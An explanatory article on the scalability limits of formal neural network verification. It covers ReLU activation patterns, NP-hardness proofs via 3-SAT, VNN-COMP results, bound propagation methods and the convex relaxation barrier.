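# The scalability limits of formal neural network verification

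## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that every input in a stated set leads to an acceptable output. The practice comes from hardware and software engineering, where engineers prove properties of circuits and programs instead of relying on tests alone. Such proofs exist for small and some mid-sized neural networks but not for the largest models. Four obstacles contribute to this, and discussions of "scalability" often fail to distinguish them. The problem is hard in the worst case for every known algorithm. Fast methods compute bounds that are too loose to decide whether the property holds. The computation can exceed the capacity of the available hardware, and for many tasks nobody has written down a property to prove.

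### The verification question

A feedforward network is a function f that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, one layer at a time. Each hidden layer takes the values zᵢ₋₁ of the layer before it, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry:

zᵢ = max(0, Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), starting from z₀ = x.

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of zᵢ belongs to one neuron. The last layer normally has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as constants.

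Verifying a neural network f means determining whether f(x) lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs for every x in a set X of allowed inputs. Together, X and Y form the specification. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that f violates the specification.

The standard example is local robustness. Suppose a classifier gives each label a score, picks the label with the highest score, and classifies an image x₀ as a 7. X contains every image in which each pixel is within a small number ε of the same pixel in x₀. Y contains every output in which 7 has the highest score. This specification covers only images near x₀ and requires only that the classification stay the same, so a network can satisfy it even if x₀ is not a 7.

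Other specifications depend on what the network's inputs and outputs represent. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the network advises the one with the lowest score. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give one of the engineers' rules, which is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Here X is a box, with a range for each of the five inputs, and Y contains the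 outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved this rule for all 42 networks on which they checked it, at an average of about eleven minutes per network.

Testing cannot give the same assurance as verification. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a fault somewhere in a continuous range of inputs. Attacks, which follow the network's gradients towards a counterexample, are more effective than random tests but can also miss counterexamples. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often this happens on MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers. For one network at ε = 0.4, with pixel values running from 0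 to 1, a strong attack produced a misclassification for 39.22% of test images. Counterexamples existed for 48.98%, so the attack missed them for almost one image in ten.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete method is still sound, but it may return "unknown" for a property that holds.

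A "proof" from an unsound method is worth little, and the scoring of VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition held since 2020, reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest edition a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. A complete method is guaranteed to settle every question only if it has unlimited time. Under a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues note, it leaves some questions open, like an incomplete method, although a longer limit lets it settle more of them.

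Even a sound proof usually applies to an idealised network, because many verification algorithms model the network with real numbers, while the running network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary of Y may no longer be one when the same network runs on different software.

### Linear regions and unstable neurons

The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. An activation pattern specifies, for every neuron, whether its input is positive (the neuron is active) or negative (inactive). For a fixed pattern, active neurons pass their inputs on unchanged and inactive ones output zero, so the network becomes a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which simplifies to a single map Ax + c. The inputs that produce the pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a convex region with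 flat sides, and the network equals Ax + c on that region. If X and Y also have flat sides, linear programming can quickly check whether any input from X in that region produces an output outside Y.

Verification is difficult because there are so many possible patterns. Each neuron has two states, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

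Many neurons, however, never switch within X. A verifier therefore first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input over all of X. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier must consider both cases. The exponent in 2ⁿ needs to count only the unstable neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that each neuron that tighter bounds stabilise halves the worst-case number of cases.

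For example, the two-neuron network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes |x|. If X is the interval from 1 to 2, the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive, so f(x) = x. If X is the interval from −1 to 1, both neurons are unstable and there are four possible activation patterns, but only two of them occur at more than a single point.

The number of regions is at most 2ⁿ, and real networks can have far fewer. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) starts from the classical result that one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs typically has about mᵈ/d! regions when m is much larger than d, and the full 2ᵐ only when m is at most d. A layer of 300 neurons would therefore have about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions with five inputs, but the full 2³⁰⁰ with the 784 inputs of a digit classifier. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, which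 counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space, deep networks stayed close to the same kind of count before and after training.

Having few regions also doesn't make a proof easy, because the verifier has no list of them and must also rule out activation patterns that no input produces. The work is reduced because one decision often settles many neurons at once. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed the rest. Their proofs of the head-on rule took 52,080 case splits across the 42 networks. But they also proved the general problem NP-complete, so such savings are not guaranteed.

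### What "scale" can refer to

A claim that a method scales to large networks may concern any of these quantities:

- **Neurons.** The total number of ReLUs caps the number of activation patterns.
- **Parameters.** This is the number of weights and biases, which largely determines the memory the network needs. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. VGG-16, an image classifier that serves as a VNN-COMP benchmark, has 138 million.
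- **Input dimension.** ACAS Xu has five inputs and VGG-16 has 150,528.
- **Size of the input set.** X may be a tiny neighbourhood of one image or a wide range of flight situations.
- **Unstable neurons.** Their number depends on the weights, on X and on how tight the computed bounds are.

Only the neurons, the parameters and the input dimension depend on the network alone. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines a stable neuron relative to a given specification, so the same network can have a handful of unstable neurons under one specification and thousands under another.

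Parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues timed their complete method on five MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1. Some had undergone certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove, and others had undergone adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it.

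| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 |
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 |
| Two layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.69 |
| One layer of 500 | certified | 500 | 298 | 312.43 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and therefore the same number of parameters, yet one took almost 39 times as long to verify as the other. The large convolutional network, with 48,064 ReLUs, took only about a seventh as long as the single-layer network with 500. Unstable neurons explain much of this variation but not all of it, since the large network had slightly more of them than the single-layer one. It was still faster partly because the initial bounds alone ruled out nearly seven of its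 nine wrong labels on average, and none for the single-layer network.

The input set matters just as much. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds over all valid images instead of over the ε-neighbourhood of the image being verified, the average time for the main search on the same network rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. The VGG-16 benchmark also varies the input set. Its specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values, while the parameter count stays at 138 million.

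Training can change how hard a network is to verify without changing its architecture. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, began with an adversarially trained MNIST network that a verifier, given an hour per image, could prove robust on 19% of the images tried. After they pushed most small weights to zero, the figure was 89.13% with two minutes per image. Adding a training term that rewards stable neurons made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. A network can also be made harder to verify without changing the function it computes. ReluSplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe among the competition's benchmarks, does this by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable.

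### The survey by Liu and colleagues

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020; published as a monograph in 2021) is the fullest comparison of early methods. It puts 18 methods into one notation and reimplements them in the programming language Julia. Each method takes a network, an input set X with flat sides, and an output set Y that either has flat sides or is the outside of such a set. The possible answers are "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Depending on the method, the answer comes with a counterexample, the largest disturbance the network tolerates, or the set of outputs the network can reach. The survey classifies all 18 methods as sound but only some as complete.

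Liu and colleagues trace the methods back to three ideas. Reachability methods, which use one of them, compute the outputs that the whole input set X can produce. ExactReach, for example, pushes X through the network one layer at a time. The weights and biases stretch and shift the set, and the ReLUs cut it wherever a neuron's input changes sign. With two neurons, a single piece can become four, one for each combination of signs. After the last layer, the method checks whether every piece lies inside Y. The result is exact, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with each layer. Other reachability methods merge the pieces into one larger shape that contains them all, a relaxation that makes these methods incomplete.

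Optimization methods treat the network as a list of constraints and look for an input that satisfies them while violating the property. MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, gives each unstable neuron a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input x, output y and bounds l and u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons don't need this variable. General-purpose software for mixed integer programming (optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers) then finds the smallest disturbance that breaks the property, or shows that X contains none.

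The third idea is to search through the cases, always in combination with reachability or optimization. Reluplex, the program that verified ACAS Xu, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It represents each neuron's input and output as separate variables, whose values may at first violate the neuron's activation function. It then repairs these violations one by one. If the same neuron needs repair several times, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where the neuron is active and a case where it is inactive, explores one of them, and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction. In the worst case, it visits all 2ⁿ combinations of cases for the n undecided neurons.

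The survey's own comparison used three settings. On a toy network with two hidden layers of two neurons, all 16 methods tested gave the right answer. The main test used 150 local robustness properties, which combined three MNIST classifiers (with 2, 4 and 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons), 25 images, and ε values of 0.02 and 0.05. Each property had a limit of 2,500 seconds. For most methods, Liu and colleagues simplified the property so that the correct digit had to outscore only one other digit. ExactReach and Reluplex finished none of the 150. For each remaining method, they recorded the share of true properties it proved. Methods with a high share tended to be slower, and average running times differed by several orders of magnitude between the methods with the highest and lowest shares. The pattern was less clear among the methods with a low share.

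The third setting was an ACAS Xu rule about distant intruders, with three of the five inputs fixed to make the problem easier. Each method had a limit of 24 hours. Reluplex proved the rule in 2,911 seconds, while ExactReach and MIPVerify ran out of time. ConvDual, an incomplete optimization method, proved it in less than a thousandth of a second, and because ConvDual is sound, its proof is as valid as Reluplex's. MaxSens, an incomplete reachability method, wrongly returned "violated" in under half a second. It produced no counterexample, so its answer amounts to "unknown".

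Liu and colleagues also compared ways of computing the initial bounds on a network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons. Plain interval arithmetic took 97 microseconds and gave the loosest bounds. The fast alternative to exact computation that gave the tightest bounds took 20 to 30 seconds. For most techniques, the bounds loosened with depth.

Liu and colleagues conclude that completeness trades off against scalability: complete methods run slower on larger networks, and incomplete ones leave more true properties unproven. The overall trend is convincing, but the individual timings deserve less weight. The code was written for readability rather than speed, and some of it simplifies the original tools. Their version of MIPVerify timed out on a network with 300 ReLUs, whereas the original had handled an image classifier with 107,496 and reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. The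 input sets also differed. The smaller network was tested over a range of distances and angles, and the image classifier over a narrow neighbourhood of each image, so the timings do not separate the effect of the code from that of the inputs.

Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) said that constraint-based methods, which include MIPVerify and Reluplex, could handle networks with around a hundred thousand ReLUs. That figure is based on the same image classifiers, which were verified for small values of ε and had been trained in ways that made them easier to verify.

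## What the hardness theorems prove

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For verification, this size is the number of digits needed to write down the network and the specification. An algorithm is considered efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm.

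### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence of polynomial length that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether a specification has a counterexample is such a problem, because the counterexample serves as the certificate and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. An efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

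The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short, quickly checkable certificate. Deciding whether a specification holds is one of these problems, since a counterexample certifies a "no". For ReLU networks this problem is coNP-complete. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic (that raising an input never lowers the output) is coNP-complete too. No known kind of certificate for "yes" is always short. A verifier can record every case it worked through, but there may be exponentially many. If every specification that holds had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers also consider unlikely.

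The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this asymmetry. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept "violated" only if the output breaks the specification. They have no comparable check for "holds". Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to supply proofs as a longer-term goal.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

Katz and colleagues showed that verification is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation, so one clause might be "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

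In the translation, each variable becomes a network input, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For a clause with three literals, y is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these values over all m clauses, so it equals m exactly when every clause is true. An input that produces m is a counterexample to the specification "the output stays below m", so a complete verifier for that specification would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

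This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but linear constraints that allow both values also allow everything in between. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude the intermediate values with extra neurons that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 passes this test. At x = 1/2, for example, both terms are 0. Setting all inputs to 1/2 also gives every clause y = 1, because the three literals add up to 1.5, so even an unsatisfiable formula would appear to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which takes two ReLUs and equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had fixed the same error differently in a later version of their paper.

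The proof that the problem is in NP also had a gap. A counterexample is quick to check only if its numbers do not have too many digits, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that such a counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern as the certificate. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has one with polynomially many digits. The theorem therefore holds despite the flaws in its original proof.

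The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of unstable ReLUs. With k unstable ReLUs, a verifier needs to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so for any fixed k the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the network.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. They also proved it NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive, and zero), using a construction with eight layers.

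### One clause with four ReLUs

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an encoding that is simple enough to work through by hand. It has one hidden layer and needs no extra neurons to exclude intermediate values. Take the clause "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃" and write a = x₁, b = 1 − x₂ and c = x₃ for the values of its literals. The clause contributes

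(2/3) · [max(0, a − 1/2) + max(0, b − 1/2) + max(0, c − 1/2)] − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

to the output. When the inputs are 0 or 1, each true literal adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 through its own ReLU. The fourth ReLU subtracts 1/3 for every true literal after the first.

| True literals | Added by three ReLUs | Subtracted by the fourth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
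| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Intermediate inputs don't raise the maximum output. For example, a clause whose three literals are all 1/2 contributes −1/6. Soltanalian proved that rounding every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers the network's output. The maximum over all inputs between 0 and 1 is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. This maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise.

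Here X is a whole cube. Local robustness concerns only a small neighbourhood of one input, but it is no easier in the worst case. Suppose a classifier has two labels, A with a constant score of (m − 1/2)/3 and B with the output of Soltanalian's network as its score. At the centre of the cube, where every input is 1/2, B scores −m/6 and the classifier picks A. It picks A everywhere in the cube exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 1/(2ε) and adjusting its biases shrinks the cube to a neighbourhood of radius ε and leaves everything else unchanged. For ε = 0.01 the weights become 50 times larger, which is unusual for a trained network, but the theorem covers all networks.

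### Approximation, few inputs and noisy weights

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. This matters for verification because most specifications don't require the exact maximum. For example, if the output must stay below 10 and its true maximum is 3, an upper bound within a factor of two of the maximum is enough. The problem is hard even for networks whose maximum is either zero or positive. An approximation within a fixed factor would have to be zero when the maximum is zero and positive otherwise, so computing it would decide whether the network ever produces a positive output, which is already NP-hard.

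Allowing an absolute error doesn't help much either. Soltanalian uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. In the four-ReLU encoding, the maximum is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others. An efficient method that always came within m/60 of the maximum would tell them apart. So if P ≠ NP, every fast and sound method computes loose bounds for some networks. The theorems don't show which networks those are for any particular method, or whether anyone would ever train one.

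Having few inputs helps more, up to a point. The translations above need one input per variable, so they do not apply to a network with, say, five inputs. Suppose a network has d inputs and ℓ layers, including the output layer, with at most n neurons in each hidden layer. It then has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and an algorithm can check each one. With d and ℓ fixed, this takes polynomial time, but the exponent is large. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives an upper limit of about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, regions.

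A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. Its running time might be 2ᵈ · n³ instead of nᵈ. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, the first is about 10¹² steps and the second is 10³⁰. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable and form the class FPT. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that probably have no such algorithm. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever produces a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d. If FPT ≠ W[1], this rules out fixed-parameter tractability for networks with one or more hidden layers. For one hidden layer, their proof starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, and the number of network inputs it needs grows only in proportion to k.

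Froese and colleagues obtain a sharper bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, which would exclude even a running time such as 2^√v for v variables. If it holds, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs d when the number of layers ℓ is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when d is fixed. They therefore call the enumeration of all regions essentially optimal. The bound does not exclude an algorithm with a smaller constant in the exponent, which would matter a great deal in practice. An exponent one tenth as large would reduce 50³⁰ to 50³, or 125,000.

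Verification can remain hard even when networks are narrow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input and four neurons per layer, although it takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) covers networks with four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer that repeatedly receive their own output as their next input. It shows that if the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a network ever reaches a given set of outputs. Replacing real numbers with the rounded ones that computers use doesn't make the worst case easier either. Wurm reports a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification with rounded numbers is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains both NP and coNP,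 if the specification may refer to individual bits.

Verification can remain hard even when a network's weights are changed slightly at random. Soltanalian considered an adversary who chooses the network, after which every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian proved that, unless NP ⊆ BPP, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every choice the adversary can make. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, and most researchers believe that it does not contain NP. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming is very slow on some specially constructed problems, but small random changes to the numbers in those problems make it fast on average.

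The proof again depends on Håstad's theorem. Without it, the maxima for a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula might differ by only 1/3, and noise in thousands of weights could easily hide that difference. With a tenth of the unsatisfiable formula's clauses false, a threshold of 19m/60 lies at least m/60 from the maximum in either case, while the noise moves the output by less than m/100 on average. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). The same calculation fails at twice the noise level, so the result does not cover larger disturbances.

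Apart from the undecidability result, all these limits depend on conjectures: P ≠ NP, NP ≠ coNP, FPT ≠ W[1], NP ⊄ BPP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would refute all five. They remain the field's standard assumptions, and Froese and colleagues still relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September 2026.

### Does NP-hardness explain why verification scales badly?

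Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. It is reasonable to assume that P ≠ NP, in which case no efficient algorithm verifies every ReLU network. This alone does not show that verification cannot scale, though Sälzer and Lange come close to drawing that conclusion when they note that no known algorithm scales to large networks and call this "not a big surprise" in view of NP-completeness.

The conclusion also requires that the networks people want to verify be among the hard ones, and none of the theorems shows this. The proofs use networks whose weights encode logical formulas, rather than networks trained on data. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues, who proved the original theorem, expected poor performance in the worst case but added that programs for NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT often perform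 reasonably well in practice.

NP-hardness also poorly explains why small networks are easier to verify than large ones. Verification is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, so the result applies to architectures that verifiers handle routinely as well as to the largest models.

The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU consists of the kind of problem that the hardness proofs use. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it to test verifiers for bugs, because the correct answers are known in advance. It contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer of up to 700 ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 instances in the 2026 competition: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright. The rules cap the total time limit for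 a benchmark at six hours, which is an average of 3.6 minutes per instance here. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so the tools cannot have tried them one by one.

Other tools were much better at finding counterexamples than at proving properties. NNV and n2v found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the 50 properties that hold. ACT found all 50 counterexamples and proved one property.

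The four perfect scores show that verifiers can quickly solve many instances of an NP-hard problem, even when the networks are built directly from 3-SAT. The theorems concern how the running time grows on the hardest formulas of every size, so these scores do not contradict them. The benchmark contains random formulas with at most 100 variables. A tool whose running time doubled with every ten additional variables could get a perfect score and still need 2⁹⁰ times as long for a formula with 1,000 variables as for one with 100.

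## Why faster methods give looser answers

An exact verifier has to work out which combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. Faster methods skip that work and compute bounds, for example an upper limit on the output that certainly holds but may lie above the true maximum. The tightness of a bound is how close it comes to the true extreme value. A small network is enough to show where tightness is lost and what it costs to regain it. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

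y = max(0, p) + max(0, q), where p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5, which holds because y never exceeds 2. When both neurons are active, y = p + q = 2x₁, and when only one is active, y equals p or q.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, one layer at a time. If a layer computes Wv + b and its inputs satisfy l ≤ v ≤ u, its outputs lie within

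W(l + u)/2 + b ± |W|(u − l)/2,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. A ReLU then turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Each layer takes two matrix multiplications, so the whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, p and q each range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and the bound on y is 4. Both ranges are exact, but y never reaches 4 because p is 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where q is 0. Adding the two maximum outputs gives a loose bound because intervals contain no information about how p and q depend on each other.

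### The triangle relaxation and linear bounds

A relaxation replaces a neuron's exact behaviour with a larger, simpler set that contains it. For an unstable neuron with input z and bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation allows every output r that satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The boundary of the last inequality is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together, the three inequalities enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Linear programming can find the largest output that such constraints allow.

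With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. The bound on y becomes (p/2 + 1) + (q/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This improves on 4 because the x₂ terms cancel, but it still exceeds 2.5, so the method returns "unknown". The excess appears at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second neuron's input and true output are both 0 but the triangle allows an output of 1.

The upper line depends on l and u, so the tightest version of this method solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron before bounding the output. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

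CROWN and DeepPoly, which are mathematically the same method, avoid linear programming by keeping only one line on each side:

λz ≤ r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The method starts from the output and substitutes these lines for the neurons, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result has the form y ≤ Ax + c. Over all inputs within ε of x₀, the right-hand side is at most Ax₀ + c plus ε times the sum of the absolute values in A. The method makes a separate pass back through the earlier layers for every hidden neuron, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

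CROWN gives an upper bound of 3 for the example, the same as the triangle relaxation, because both neurons have positive coefficients. Its lower bound can be looser because it keeps only one lower line per neuron, with a slope λ that must be chosen. Setting λ = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which only proves y ≥ −2, while λ = 0 gives the exact bound of 0. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, so it doesn't require this choice.

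### How looseness grows with depth

Interval bounds can become loose even in a network without ReLUs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Two such layers produce (2x₁, 2x₂), whose entries lie between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4. Every further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds are exact here because substituting each layer's expressions into the next cancels the extra terms.

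Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation instead lose tightness at unstable neurons, and a loose bound in one layer can create more unstable neurons in the next. Suppose the example network has another neuron that computes max(0, y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2, this neuron is always inactive. But if a verifier has only established that y lies between 0 and 3, it must treat the neuron as unstable, and the triangle relaxation then allows outputs up to 0.5. Salman and colleagues warn that this accumulation of looseness across layers can be a serious problem in very deep networks. It also slows complete methods by leaving them with more unstable neurons.

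### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many fast bounding methods, but it was unclear how much better new ones could be. Salman and colleagues proved that no method in a large class of them could give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation does when linear programming computes every neuron's l and u exactly. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

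They then computed the limit to see whether a better algorithm of the same kind would help. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. In one experiment, they measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within ε. An attack gives a lower bound on robust error, and a sound verifier gives an upper bound. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver is the mixed integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, limited to an hour per image. Where it ran out of time, the table shows a range.

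| Training | ε | Error on unaltered images | Attack | Exact solver | Tightest triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

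For the adversarially trained network, the extra computation lowered the upper bound from 71.34% to 61.59%, but the exact solver had already shown that the true figure was at most 34.37%. At least 27 percentage points of the remaining error therefore came from the relaxation itself, and no algorithm within the class could have removed them. For the networks with certified training, the bounds were already close to the exact values.

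A second experiment estimated the largest ε at which a network is robust around an image. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the largest ε at which the relaxations could prove robustness was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which an attack succeeded. This comparison used only ten images per dataset, and some of the gap may exist because the attack missed counterexamples.

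### Relaxations that pass the barrier

The triangle relaxation treats a neuron's input z as a single number and ignores the values that z is computed from. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but takes these values into account. In the example, this yields

max(0, x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

both of which hold because no input exceeds 1 in absolute value. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm that used such inequalities proved more than the best possible algorithm behind the barrier could.

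Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several neurons together. In the example, p and q cannot both be large, because |p| + |q| is at most 2. The smallest convex set that describes both neurons at once therefore satisfies

max(0, p) + max(0, q) ≤ 1 + (p + q)/2,

whereas two separate triangles give 2 + (p + q)/2. The new bound is 1 + x₁, which is again at most 2. An inequality like this one, which holds for the real network but excludes some of the points that a relaxation allows, is a cutting plane. Here it excludes the point x₁ = x₂ = 1 with neuron outputs 2 and 1, which was responsible for the bound of 3.

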